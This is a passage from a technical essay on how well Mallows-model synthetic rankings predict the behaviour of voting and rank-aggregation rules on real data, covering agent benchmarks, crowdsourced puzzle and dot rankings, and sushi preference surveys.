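According to the abstract, proportional representation succeeds at phi = 0.6 because of how it chooses tasks. The method can restrict sampling to a representative subset, but Lanctot and colleagues tried eight subset settings and used the best one, which kept all 50 tasks. They suggest in an appendix that the benefit may instead come from averaging the scores within each task before voting. Elo and most of the other methods count every noisy comparison as a separate vote. Most of the algorithms also choose tasks uniformly at random, so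 the experiment provides more evidence about how to combine scores than about which task to run next.

Replacing the Mallows model with a Plackett–Luce model gave consistent results. Adding eight near-copies of existing agents did too, as averaging and basic UCB still performed best even though errors rose. Both variations turn task rankings into scores in the same way as the original experiment.

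### Why averaging failed on Atari

For the Atari test, Lanctot and colleagues used published means and standard deviations on 57 games for eight players, including a human expert, a random player and several learning algorithms. They rescaled each game so that the lowest mean was 0 and the highest 100, then simulated noisy scores as before. Averaging, which had been one of the best methods, was now the worst.

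The level of disagreement among the games does not explain this. Fifteen of the 57 game rankings (26 percent) order at least eight pairs differently from the overall ranking. In a Mallows model with eight items, that share is 1.4 percent at phi = 0.3 and 39 percent at phi = 0.6, and averaging did well at both.

A likelier cause is step 3 of the generator. Eight uniform draws between 0 and 100 are evenly spaced on average, so the first-placed agent averages 89, the second 78, and so on down to 11. An agent's average score is therefore a noisy version of its Borda score, and Borda does well on Mallows data. Real scores can be far less evenly spaced. Suppose agents x, y and z score 100, 10 and 0 in one game and 95, 100 and 0 in each of two others. Agent y beats x in two of the three games and leads the Kemeny ranking, but x has the higher average, 97 against 70. A tester who had seen only the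 synthetic results would have recommended averaging. Changing phi or switching to Plackett–Luce would not have exposed the problem.

The Atari ranking of the other methods also needs careful interpretation. Because no true ranking exists, Lanctot and colleagues used the Kemeny ranking of the players across the 57 games, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate under a Mallows model. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) introduced the winning method, which is designed to approximate the Kemeny ranking by replacing the count of reversed pairs with a smooth function that gradient descent can minimise. Its lead over Elo, a factor of 1.7 at k = 3 and 1.3 at k = 8, therefore shows that it finds the Kemeny ranking quickly, but not whether that is the right ranking of the players.

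The method's main advantage is speed on large problems. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to rank 16 candidates, citing the roughly 2 × 10^13 possible orders. An exact solution was probably feasible at that size, since Ali and Meila's integer program handled 50 items.

### Adding uniformly random rankings

An earlier study, *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2022), used Mallows data to test what happens when some of the base rankings are worthless. Goswami, Challu and colleagues wanted to choose the best program for spotting unusual events in data such as heart recordings, without expert-labelled examples. They ranked the candidate programs by several indirect measures, such as how well each finds artificial anomalies, and combined the rankings with Borda.

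One experiment tested how bad measures affect the result, using profiles of 50 rankings of 50 or 100 items. Some rankings came from a Mallows model with theta = 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, and the rest, which represented bad measures, were uniformly random. As the number of random rankings rose, the Borda consensus moved further from the Mallows model's modal ranking.

In a plain Mallows profile, every ranking comes from the same distribution, so an unusual ranking is just an unlikely draw. Contamination adds random rankings that carry no information, and a method can try to find and remove these outliers. If a share q of the rankings is random, the expected margin on every pair is multiplied by 1 − q, so it shrinks but keeps its sign. By the Hoeffding calculation used earlier, a majority-based rule then needs 1/(1 − q)² times as many rankings, or four times as many when half are random.

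Goswami and colleagues look for outliers by measuring each ranking's influence, which is the average Kendall tau distance between the Borda consensus and the rankings in the profile, minus the same average recomputed without that ranking. Suppose a profile has three copies of a b c and one c b a. The consensus is a b c, and the average distance is 3/4. Without c b a the average falls to 0, so that ranking has an influence of 0.75. Without one of the copies it rises to 1, so each copy has an influence of −0.25. High influence therefore identifies the ranking that disagrees with the majority, which is the bad ranking only if most rankings are good. If c b a were the truth, removing the ranking with the highest influence would discard the only correct one.

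On the synthetic data, influence identified the outliers almost perfectly, but the test was easy. Even at the noisiest setting, theta = 0.05 with 50 items, a Mallows ranking orders about 36 percent of item pairs differently from the modal ranking, compared with 50 percent for a random ranking. That gap is about three standard deviations. The application had only 19 candidate programs, and the final method combined only five measures.

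Results on real data were mixed. Higher influence went with lower quality in six of nine datasets, and the relationship was statistically significant in four. Selecting the single measure with the lowest influence was never significantly worse than choosing a program using labels for a fifth of the data. But that result depends on the five measures, which Goswami and colleagues had picked using labels. Performance fell when they included all 17, some of which were worse than random choice. The worst group favoured programs whose output resembled that of other programs, and it probably did badly because bad programs resembled one another. Synthetic data with uniformly random outliers cannot reproduce errors that agree with one another.

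### Are tasks noisy copies of one ranking?

Both studies assume that one true ranking underlies the data. In a Mallows profile, the tasks are also independent once that ranking is fixed, so an agent that does surprisingly well on one programming task is no more likely to do well on the next. If agents specialise, this independence fails, and the overall ranking depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose that x is better at programming and y at mathematics. A benchmark with 60 programming tasks and 40 mathematics tasks puts x first, and one with the reverse mix puts y first. Adding tasks in the same proportions makes each ranking more certain but does not resolve the disagreement between them.

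There is good evidence that language models differ mainly in overall ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts the share at 79 percent for a set of frontier models. A single ranking is therefore a reasonable approximation for separating strong models from weak ones.

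Benchmarks can order closely matched models differently even when one factor explains most of the variance in scores. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one component explains 95 percent of the variance in cybersecurity scores, yet two benchmarks of vulnerability scoring rank the same 10 models with a Kendall correlation of only 0.29. Ignoring ties, they disagree on about 35 percent of pairs. The two benchmarks also extract and score answers differently, so the disagreement may not reflect different skills. Task familiarity can also affect rankings. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agree much better after the models train on each task.

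A model's advantage on a particular benchmark recurs across that benchmark's tasks, so it does not average out like Mallows noise. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) separates these advantages from the noise of individual tasks, using results from nine agent benchmarks. The task noise shrinks as the total number of tasks grows, while the benchmark-specific advantages shrink only as benchmarks are added. The paper projects that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 would mean that only lasting differences between models affect the scores. A plain Mallows generator would show no benefit from adding benchmarks in this way, because it treats all tasks as interchangeable.

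The same analysis supports a limited version of the single-ranking assumption. The shared ability that Hardy and colleagues estimated for each model predicted rankings on four other benchmarks better than the model's average score did (mean Kendall correlation of 0.79 versus 0.46), although three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models.

Pairwise results may not reveal that users or tasks fall into factions. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two populations with identical pairwise votes on six models. In the first, 60 percent of users rank the models a b c d e f and 40 percent rank them in reverse. In the second, ten equal groups each hold a different ranking, all with f in fourth place. Elo and Kemeny return a b c d e f for both populations, although 40 percent of users in the first rank f top and nobody in the second does.

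Haghtalab and colleagues found that seven models ranked first in at least one of the 20 largest prompt categories on LMArena, a website where users vote between the answers of two language models. Some of that variety may be sampling error, since the smallest categories each contain only about 2 percent of the comparisons. In their simulations, they gave each category its own modal ranking.

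## Simulated votes compared with human votes on puzzles and dots

A rule that performs best on Mallows data is worth choosing only if it also does well on human rankings. Testing this requires people to rank items whose true order is known. For *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* (2013), Mao, Procaccia and Chen collected thousands of such rankings and ran the same five aggregation rules on simulated and human votes.

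### The simulation

Mao and colleagues drew 100,000 simulated profiles at each noise level of two models. Each profile contains ten rankings of four items. One model is Condorcet's version of the Mallows model, in which p is the chance of judging a pair correctly. They varied p from 0.55 to 0.67, which corresponds to phi from 0.82 down to 0.49.

In the other model, from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, every item has a true strength. A voter perceives each strength with a separate, normally distributed error, then ranks the items by perceived strength. The simulation spaces the true strengths evenly, with gaps of 0.1 to 0.4 between neighbours. Mao and colleagues do not state the variance of the errors. If it is 1, a voter puts two neighbours in the right order with probability 0.53 at the smallest gap and 0.61 at the largest, so these votes are generally noisier than the Condorcet ones.

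Three of the five rules are plurality, Borda and Kemeny. The other two are maximin, which scores each item by its worst head-to-head result, and Thurstone, which estimates the items' strengths from all the pairwise comparisons and sorts by the estimates. Mao and colleagues counted first-place mistakes, where a rule fails to put the best item on top, and total mistakes, the Kendall tau distance from the output to the true ranking. They averaged over tied outcomes, so a two-way tie for first place that includes the best item counts as half a mistake.

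Plurality was the worst rule for finding the best item under both models. For ranking all four items, plurality and maximin both did poorly. Borda was almost always the best of the simple rules and nearly matched the Thurstone rule, but Kemeny made slightly fewer mistakes under Condorcet noise with p above 0.6.

At higher noise, Kemeny made more total mistakes than Borda. This is consistent with Kemeny having the best chance of getting the whole ranking exactly right. Borda's success at finding the best item in very noisy votes also fits Young's argument.

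In simulations, the rule that matches the model used to generate the votes tends to do best. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) compares rules on ten items under Mallows and Plackett–Luce noise, and the maximum-likelihood rule for each model tends to come closest to the truth. Human votes don't come from a model the researcher chose, so no rule has this built-in advantage.

### Puzzles and dots

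The human voters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some tasks showed four sliding puzzles, each with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three board, and asked workers to rank them by the minimum number of moves needed to solve them. A search algorithm supplied the right answer. Other tasks asked workers to rank four pictures by number of dots, and each picture had too many dots to count easily.

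| Difficulty | Moves from the solution | Dots in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 5, 8, 11, 14 | 200, 209, 218, 227 |
| Second | 7, 10, 13, 16 | 200, 207, 214, 221 |
| Third | 9, 12, 15, 18 | 200, 205, 210, 215 |
| Hardest | 11, 14, 17, 20 | 200, 203, 206, 209 |

The experimenters could therefore adjust the noise, but it still came from the workers. *Experimental Studies of Human Behavior in Social Computing Systems* (Mao, 2015) describes some of the precautions. To draw 207 dots, the software divided the picture into 207 equal cells and placed one dot at random in each, which kept dots from overlapping. It also saved the pictures in a format whose file size did not reveal the number of dots.

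Mao and colleagues made 40 sets of four items at each difficulty level and collected about 20 rankings of each set, for a total of about 3,200 rankings per task. Workers first took a short quiz, then earned 10 cents per ranking and could submit at most five rankings a day. The items started in random order in a square, so a worker who made no effort would not reproduce any particular order. About 1,300 people contributed to the final data.

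To match the simulation, the comparison used random subsets of ten rankings from each set. Every rule received the same subsets, and paired t-tests checked whether the differences between rules were larger than chance would produce.

### Where the order of the rules changed

All five rules made more mistakes as the tasks became harder. The graphs of the human results run from 0.1 to 0.5 first-place mistakes per profile and from 0.6 to 1.8 total mistakes. Random guessing would average 0.75 and 3. The comparison between rules came out alike for puzzles and dots:

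| Goal | Simulated votes | Human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best item | Plurality worst; Borda best almost throughout | Borda consistently among the worst; plurality never worst |
| Rank all four items | Plurality and maximin clearly behind; Borda best, with Kemeny slightly ahead when p is above 0.6 | Plurality and maximin clearly behind; no clear winner among Borda, Kemeny and the Thurstone rule |

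The simulation predicted fairly well how the rules would compare at ranking all the items. Where plurality and maximin did worse than the other rules in the human data, almost all the differences were significant at the 0.01 level. The simulation was misleading about how the rules would compare at finding the best item. In the human data, Borda's disadvantage was significant at the 0.01 level at several points, and plurality's predicted disadvantage did not appear.

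Mao and colleagues conclude that the results favor plurality for choosing a single winner, especially since each voter names one choice instead of giving a full ranking. The evidence that plurality does about as well as Borda is stronger than the evidence that it does better. An earlier paper on the puzzles alone, *Social Choice for Human Computation* (Mao, Procaccia and Chen, 2012), reports p-values for the difference in first-place mistakes between plurality and Borda. From the easiest level to the hardest, they are 0.10, 0.93, 0.58 and 0.72, so none of the four differences is significant. Each test uses only 40 sets of puzzles, too few to detect the small differences found with 100,000 simulated profiles.

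The 2012 paper's main result was that Kemeny beat every other rule at finding the best puzzle, with p-values below 0.003 at all four levels, and also had the fewest total mistakes. The 2013 paper withdrew this result because the Kemeny program broke ties incorrectly.

Such ties are common with ten voters, although the earlier paper called them rare. If each voter orders two neighbours correctly with probability 0.6, the vote on that pair splits 5 to 5 about 20 percent of the time. A program that tries the true order first and keeps the first ranking with the lowest score would resolve every tie in favour of the true order. Synthetic data offer a simple check for faults of this kind, whatever the actual error was. On uniformly random votes, every rule should put the best of four items first 25 percent of the time, and a program that does better is using the true order.

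### Uneven effort among workers

The order of the rules must have changed because of the pattern of the errors, not the amount of noise. In a model that Mao later fitted to the human rankings, workers ordered neighbouring items correctly about 64 percent of the time at the easiest level of both tasks and about 56 percent at the hardest, both within the simulated range of 55 to 67 percent.

For the puzzles, Mao and colleagues point to differences between workers. The simulation gives every voter the same accuracy, but the workers reported very different amounts of effort. Most compared the puzzles quickly in their heads, some used pencil and paper or built a physical puzzle, and a few wrote programs to compute the exact number of moves.

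A calculation shows that this can reverse the order of plurality and Borda. The best item's lead over the runner-up is measured in first places for plurality and in points for Borda. Each ranking adds to the lead an amount that has some mean and variance. The expected lead equals the lead's standard deviation after n rankings, where n is that variance divided by the square of that mean. A smaller n means that the rule separates the two items faster.

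| Voters ranking four items | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| All alike, p = 0.55 | 166 | 119 |
| All alike, p = 0.60 | 35 | 29 |
| All alike, p = 0.667 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| Half with p = 0.833, half guessing at random | 6.1 | 14.2 |

The last two rows have the same overall accuracy on this pair, since the average of 0.833 and 0.5 is 0.667. Borda and plurality need almost the same number of rankings when the voters are alike, but Borda needs more than twice as many as plurality when half the voters are careful and half guess. A careful voter usually puts the runner-up directly below the best item, which adds one point to the best item's Borda lead over it. A voter who guesses can shift that lead by up to three points in either direction. Under plurality, a guess shifts the lead by at most one vote, and half the time it goes to neither of the two items and leaves the lead unchanged.

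This mixture is an illustration, because nobody has measured what share of the workers guessed. It shows that the reversal doesn't require unusual behaviour. A tester could include such a mixture by drawing rankings from several Mallows models with the same modal ranking and different values of phi. *SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) mentions earlier theoretical work on such populations, which it calls concentric mixtures.

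If the tester knows how reliable each voter is, a better remedy than plurality is to weight the votes. Suppose voter i has a separate consensus parameter theta_i. The probability of the profile is then proportional to

exp(−(sum over i of theta_i × d_i))

where d_i is the distance from voter i's ranking to the proposed modal ranking. The most likely modal ranking minimises the weighted sum of distances, which makes it a Kemeny ranking in which each vote counts in proportion to theta_i. A voter who guesses has a theta of 0 and drops out. In the half-and-half example, a head-to-head majority of all voters needs 8 rankings by the measure in the table. With the guessers removed it needs 2.5, counting the discarded rankings, which is less than half of plurality's 6.1.

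In practice the method has to estimate reliability from the same votes. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) does this for Thurstone's model by allowing rankers to differ in accuracy. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses variants of that method as baselines, along with CrowdBT, which estimates each annotator's reliability from pairwise comparisons. Such estimates improve with the number of rankings per person, which averages about five in the puzzle and dot data.

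### Errors that depend on position

Differences in effort are a less obvious explanation for the simulation's failure on the dots. Mao and colleagues designed that task so that extra effort would help little, and workers often commented that they could find no new way to approach it. Mao and colleagues therefore expected similar accuracy from everyone and were more surprised by this failure than by the one on the puzzles. Some workers may still have barely looked at the pictures, since the 2012 paper describes some of the puzzle submissions as close to spam.

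Human accuracy also varied along the ranking, whereas a Mallows model makes every pair of neighbours equally hard to order. In Mao's fitted model, workers at the hardest puzzle level correctly ordered the two puzzles nearest the solution 60 percent of the time, but the two furthest from it only 54 percent of the time. Puzzles a few moves from the solution are easier to judge than puzzles many moves away.

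Errors of this kind favour plurality, which uses only the top item in each ranking. In an extreme case, each voter has a one-in-three chance of recognising the best of four items and ranks everything else at random. By the measure used above, plurality then needs 5 rankings and Borda needs 7.5, because the random order of the lower items adds noise to the Borda scores.

The dots results only partly fit this explanation. At the hardest level, workers ordered the first pair correctly 58 percent of the time, the middle pair 53 percent and the last pair 57 percent. At the easiest level, the first pair was slightly harder to order than the other two, which would not help plurality.

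### A reanalysis with a rule that needs no noise model

Procaccia and colleagues (2016) used the same puzzles and dots to compare eleven standard rules with a new one. The new rule takes an upper limit t on the average distance between the votes and the truth. It lists every ranking whose average distance from the votes is at most t, then returns the ranking whose largest distance from any ranking on that list is smallest. The rule is designed to protect against the worst case, but it also had the lowest average error on both tasks, well below that of Kemeny and the other standard rules. Procaccia and colleagues suggest that methods based on noise models did worse because real errors are very unlikely to follow an exact form such as the Mallows model's exponential decline.

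However, the new rule had an advantage because its limit t was the true average distance, which Procaccia and colleagues calculated from the right answer. In Condorcet's example with sixty voters, this value reveals whether the Kemeny ranking is correct. The Kemeny ranking b c a has a total distance of 76 from the votes, and a b c is next with 80. If b c a is the truth, t is 76/60, only b c a is on the list, and the rule returns it. If a b c is the truth, t is 80/60 and both rankings are on the list. The rule then returns b a c, which is one swap from each, while Kemeny still returns b c a, which is two swaps from the truth.

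Procaccia and colleagues also tested inaccurate limits, and the rule still performed best when the limit was moderately too high. But they set these limits by scaling the gap between the true average distance and the lowest possible average distance. When the Kemeny ranking is correct, that gap is zero, so the scaled limit is still exact. This information about the true ranking would help on Mallows data too, so the rule's success does not show that the noise in human votes caused Kemeny's errors. Running the rule on simulated votes with the same information would have shown whether its advantage came from that information or from the noise in human votes.

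Others cannot repeat either comparison directly from the public data, because PrefLib's *Mechanical Turk Dots (00024)* and *Mechanical Turk Puzzle (00025)* combine the 40 sets at each difficulty level into one file. The separate sets are available only on request.

### Other tasks and larger elections

The study used only four items, two tasks and workers paid 10 cents per ranking, which is a narrow basis for general advice about voting. Later studies differ too much in design to count as replications, but they show how far the result might extend.

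Hosseini and colleagues collected 12,384 responses from 1,152 Mechanical Turk workers, who judged countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Each question showed four or five items, and in most formats workers also predicted the other participants' answers. Surprisingly popular voting gives more weight to answers that are more common than people predicted, because these may come from an informed minority.

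With four-item questions and full rankings for both answers and predictions, this method raised the Kendall correlation with the truth from 0.13 to 0.54 for Copeland and from 0.40 to 0.62 for maximin. Some of the original error comes from missing comparisons, because ten four-item questions cover at most 40 of the 50 items to be ranked. The gain still suggests that workers shared some mistaken beliefs, which independent Mallows noise does not include.

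*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) scores voting rules by how well the winning statement serves as common ground. The standard rules came out in the same order on synthetic preferences and on real data from PrefLib, with Borda consistently best and plurality worst. This does not contradict the puzzle and dot results, because the score favors statements that many voters find acceptable and involves no true ranking.

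*Who is in Your Top Three?* (2019) found a mismatch in the opposite direction. It studies how many favourites each voter should name so that a sample of votes quickly identifies the winner. In a Mallows model with phi below about 0.5, naming one favourite is best, however many candidates there are. In a 2016 vote on public projects in Boston, 400 ballots naming one favourite each would have missed the eventual winner 20 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for ballots naming two or three. The winner was often among a voter's top two or three choices without being first.

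Across 33 real elections, the best number of favourites to ask for followed a pattern closest to that of a Mallows model with phi between 0.8 and 0.9. At that noise level, asking for more than one favourite is also best in the model. A low-noise simulation would have made plurality look too good for these elections, which is the opposite of the error in the puzzles and dots simulation.

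## Fitting the model to 5,000 sushi rankings

Fitting a Mallows model to real rankings and seeing how well it reproduces them checks the model more directly than comparing voting rules does. In *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2013) fitted three models to a well-known dataset from a survey by Toshihiro Kamishima, in which 5,000 restaurant customers in Japan each ranked the same ten kinds of sushi: fatty tuna, tuna, shrimp, squid, sea eel, sea urchin, salmon roe, egg, tuna roll and cucumber roll. There is no correct ranking of sushi, so the modal ranking here represents a typical taste, and the noise is variation between people.

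The ten items form 45 pairs. For each pair, Mao and colleagues compared the share of customers who preferred one item to the other with the share each fitted model predicted.

### One share for each gap

In a Mallows model, the predicted share depends only on the gap between the two items in the modal ranking. At phi = 0.8, the formula for a single pair gives:

| Gap | Calculation | Predicted share | Pairs with this gap |
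|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 1.8 | 55.6% | 9 |
| 2 | 2.6 / (1.8 × 2.44) | 59.2% | 8 |
| 3 | 4.52 / (2.44 × 2.952) | 62.8% | 7 |

The model thus describes 45 observed shares with nine numbers, one per gap, all determined by phi. The share must be the same for first and second place as for fifth and sixth, and it must rise with every extra step between two items.

Among the customers, however, fatty tuna was the clear favourite and cucumber roll clearly came last, while many neighbours in between were nearly tied. According to the model that fitted best, 69.2 percent of customers prefer fatty tuna to second-placed tuna, but only 55.4 percent prefer tuna to third-placed shrimp. Phi would have to be 0.445 to match the first share and 0.805 to match the second. With 5,000 customers, the standard error of a share is about 0.7 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

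In *Clustered Mallows Model*, Piancastelli and Friel (2024) counted pairwise preferences among the 280 respondents who grew up in Tohoku, in northern Japan. These respondents split 51 to 49 percent between tuna roll and squid, 52 to 48 between sea urchin and sea eel, and 54 to 46 between tuna and shrimp. The standard error for a sample this small is 3 points, so these shares are consistent with a tie but also with the 55.6 percent in the table. The evidence that the items in the middle of the ranking are tied comes mainly from the full data.

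A separate problem is that a Mallows model has no parameter for how much people disagree about a particular item. Opinions varied most on sea urchin, which some people love and others find disgusting, and least on tuna roll, which had steady but average support.

### Giving each item its own mean and variance

The model that fitted best is a random utility model, which extends Thurstone's model by letting the variance differ between items. Item j has a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j, and each customer's values for the items are independent. The share of customers who prefer j to k is

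Φ((μ_j − μ_k) / √(σ_j² + σ_k²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

A divisive item can then do well against a favourite. Let x have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, y have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5, and z have mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Then 88 percent of customers prefer x to y, but only 68 percent prefer x to z, although z has the lowest mean. In a Mallows model with the order x, y, z, x must beat z more often than it beats y.

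The third model, Plackett–Luce, is also a random utility model, but all its items share one variance. Each item has its own mean, so the model can represent a clear favourite above a tied middle. It cannot represent z in the example, because an item with a lower mean must lose to every rival more often than an item with a higher mean does.

In Mao and colleagues' graphs, the Mallows model systematically overestimated some shares and underestimated others. Plackett–Luce was more flexible but still deviated significantly, while the normal model followed the observed shares closely. Overfitting does not plausibly explain this close fit, since the normal model has only 20 parameters, two of which just fix the scale.

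*Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) compared the normal model with Plackett–Luce on small random samples of the sushi data. With 50 training rankings, the normal model's log-likelihood on 100 unseen rankings was 40.1 higher than Plackett–Luce's, which makes a typical unseen ranking about 1.5 times as probable under the normal model. With ten training rankings, it was 56.1 lower on average (standard deviation 89.5), so ten rankings are too few to choose between the models.

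They also report AIC, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The published difference with 50 rankings, −35.2, uses a penalty of one point for each of the ten extra parameters instead of the standard two. The corrected value of −25.2 still favours the normal model. BIC, which has a heavier penalty, does not clearly favour either model at that sample size.

A good match on pairs does not guarantee a good match on whole rankings. The normal model draws all values independently, so a customer who ranks fatty tuna highly is no more likely than anyone else to rank tuna roll highly. A mixture of Mallows models can represent groups with shared tastes. Vitelli and colleagues fitted such a mixture to the sushi data. *BayesMallows* (2019), which describes a software package for these models, obtained somewhat different groups after correcting a bug in the earlier code.

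### Puzzles and dots that are harder to tell apart

The normal model also best fit the puzzle and dot rankings from the voting experiment. Those tasks have a correct order, so a share near 50 percent means people cannot tell two items apart, not that their tastes differ.

Accuracy was lower for puzzles further from the solution at all four difficulty levels. Accuracy on the dots did not decline this way at the easier levels, which makes sense because the counts were around 200, so equal steps in the number of dots were similar percentage changes. At the hardest level, people were least certain about the middle of the ranking, as they were with sushi. Each fitted curve pools 800 rankings of 40 different sets, and Mao and colleagues consider the patterns robust because they recur across difficulty levels.

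The items' variances were more similar than in the sushi data. Plackett–Luce, which gives each item its own mean but the same variance, could therefore probably capture much of these patterns, but a Mallows model could not.

### A separate parameter for each position

Fligner and Verducci's generalised Mallows model relaxes the equal-gap restriction and keeps most of the original's convenience. For the item at position j of the modal ranking, let V_j be the number of items from below it that a particular ranking puts ahead of it. These counts add up to the Kendall tau distance. The plain model multiplies them all by the same theta, while the generalised model gives each its own:

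P(r) is proportional to exp(−(theta_1 × V_1 + … + theta_(m−1) × V_(m−1)))

As Meilă and colleagues explain, the counts are still independent and the normalising constant is still a simple product, so exact sampling is as easy as before.

If theta_1 corresponds to a phi of 0.656 and all the other thetas to 0.8, the top item beats the second in 69.2 percent of rankings, the same share as for fatty tuna over tuna in the sushi data. The second item beats the third in 55.6 percent, almost the share for tuna over shrimp. Theta_1 has no effect on the relative order of the other nine items.

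A clear loser is harder to produce, because the parameters are defined from the top of the modal order down. Suppose the modal order is b c d, b and c tie, and d never beats c. The count for b is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities in the ratio 1 : q : q². A tie between b and c requires q + q² = 1, so q is 0.618, and d still beats b in 19 percent of rankings. Defining the counts from the bottom up would allow a clear loser but make a clear favourite harder to produce.

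The extra parameters also change how to estimate the central ranking. In the plain model, the most likely central ranking is a Kemeny ranking whatever the value of theta. In the generalised model, it minimises the sum of the average counts, each weighted by its theta, so the estimate depends on the thetas. Meilă and colleagues' search can estimate the ranking and the thetas together.

Piancastelli and Friel address the tied middle more directly by replacing the modal ranking with an ordered list of groups of interchangeable items. For sushi, the groups could be a best item, eight tied items and a worst item. Piancastelli and Friel prefer this model to the plain one on both of their datasets, the Tohoku rankings and Formula 1 results, but its normalising constant has no closed form, so fitting it requires simulation or an approximation.

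### Other distances, and one learned from the data

Another option is to keep a single noise parameter but change the distance. The normalizing constant is still simple to compute for the Cayley distance and for the Hamming distance, which counts the items that are out of place. For the footrule and for Spearman's distance, which adds up squared displacements, Vitelli and colleagues use published counts of how many rankings lie at each distance. These counts are available for up to 50 items with the footrule and 14 with Spearman's distance. For more items, they approximate the constant by sampling.

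*Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* uses the data to choose from a family of distances. An item that is k places from its modal position adds k^α to the distance, so α = 1 gives the footrule and α = 2 gives Spearman's distance. The method first finds the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance to the data, then fits α and a parameter like theta by maximum likelihood.

The tests used the sushi data and experts' weekly rankings of American college teams. The last three columns give the percentage of pairs of items on which rankings drawn from each fitted model agreed with rankings not used in the fitting.

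| Ten items | Estimated α | Learned distance | Kendall tau | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball teams | 1.10 | 59.9% | 56.4% | 49.5% |
| Football teams | 0.44 | 53.5% | 52.6% | 53.3% |
| Sushi | 0.76 | 51.6% | 51.1% | 48.2% |

At the basketball value of α, the penalty for moving a team nine places is 11 times the penalty for moving it one place. At the football value it is only 2.6 times as large, which makes long moves relatively common.

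The learned distance scored highest on all three datasets, but these scores are a poor measure of fit because understating the noise can raise a model's score. If real rankings followed a Mallows model with phi = 0.8 exactly, random draws from that model would agree with them on only 55.4 percent of pairs. A model with no noise, which always returned the modal ranking, would agree on 64.7 percent.

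The sushi results are especially weak. The estimate of α had a standard deviation of 0.38 across 25 trials, even though each trial used 4,000 rankings, so the data did not determine a distance. Plackett–Luce scored worse than a coin toss on sushi and basketball. The paper suggests that overfitting may explain the basketball result, but an error in the code is more likely, because a model with nine free parameters should not overfit that badly on 700 rankings.

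With 100 teams, the learned distance appeared to outperform Kendall tau by a much wider margin. In basketball, its draws ranked the right team first 12.9 percent of the time, against 2.2 percent for Kendall tau. But the estimated α was almost 0, and at 0 the distance only counts how many teams are out of place. With the fitted noise parameter, such a model would leave fewer than two of the 100 teams in place on average and order the rest almost at random. The software allowed no team to move more than seven places, so most of the advantage must come from that limit. The reported pairwise accuracy of 96.4 percent is also inconsistent with the reported Kendall correlation of 0.564, which implies 78.2 percent.

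Even a well-estimated α would not fix the main problem with fitting the sushi rankings, because the model penalizes a move equally for every item. By symmetry, the top two items are exactly as hard to order as the bottom two, and the middle pair may differ only slightly. In a footrule model with four items, where every two units of distance multiply the probability by 0.7, the top pair is in the modal order 55.5 percent of the time and the middle pair 56.0 percent.

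### Formal tests of the model

The textbook test of fit compares how often each ranking occurs with how often the model predicts it. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible rankings, so almost all of them have a count of zero in a sample of 5,000 customers. *New algorithms and goodness-of-fit diagnostics from remarkable properties of ranking models* (2020) reviews ways around this, including a 1978 proposal by Feigin and Cohen to group rankings by their Kendall tau distance from the estimated modal ranking, which gives only 46 groups for ten items. But the grouped test cannot detect the failure seen in the sushi data. Under the model, the nine rankings at distance 1 are equally common. The test counts them together, so it misses whether customers swap the middle items far more often than the top two.

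In *Identity testing for Mallows model*, Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues (2021) designed tests that work for many items. The null hypothesis is that the rankings come from a Mallows model with a specified modal ranking and phi. When the modal ranking is known, the test adds up the distances from it to each ranking in the sample and rejects the null hypothesis if the total is too far from its expected value.

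The number of rankings needed depends on the smallest discrepancy the test must detect. Busa-Fekete and colleagues measure this discrepancy by total variation distance, the largest difference between two models' probabilities for the same event. To detect a distance of more than 0.1 with error probabilities of at most 5 percent, their bound gives 185 rankings, regardless of the number of items. A test with no assumptions about the distribution would need on the order of √(m!)/0.1² rankings for m items, or about 190,000 for ten items. With more than about 70 items, a single ranking can be enough to test phi, because it contains thousands of pairs.

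When the modal ranking is unknown, the test estimates it from half of the data by average position. It rejects if the estimate differs from the hypothesised ranking, and otherwise tests phi on the other half.

This efficiency comes from the strong assumption that some Mallows model produced the data. The alternative hypothesis is another Mallows model, so the test can distinguish between Mallows models but can't check that assumption. It could therefore wrongly suggest that a Mallows model fits the sushi data. Maximum likelihood chooses phi so that the expected distance equals the observed average. If an experimenter fitted phi to the 5,000 rankings and then tested that value on the same rankings, the total distance would match its expectation and the test would accept the model, however wrong its shares for individual pairs were.

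Busa-Fekete and colleagues experimented only on synthetic data and leave open how to test a plain Mallows model against a generalised one. For real rankings, comparing the pairwise shares is more informative. They note that Cohen and Mallows used such a comparison in 1983 to decide which of several models fitted best.

### What a more flexible generator costs

With a plain Mallows model, an experimenter chooses a modal ranking and one noise level. A normal model of ten items requires 18 numbers, any of which may affect the results. Fitting these numbers to real data helps, but the method of Azari Soufiani and colleagues is guaranteed to find the best fit only if the variances are fixed. Their program also took about 13 seconds per voter on an election with 15 candidates.

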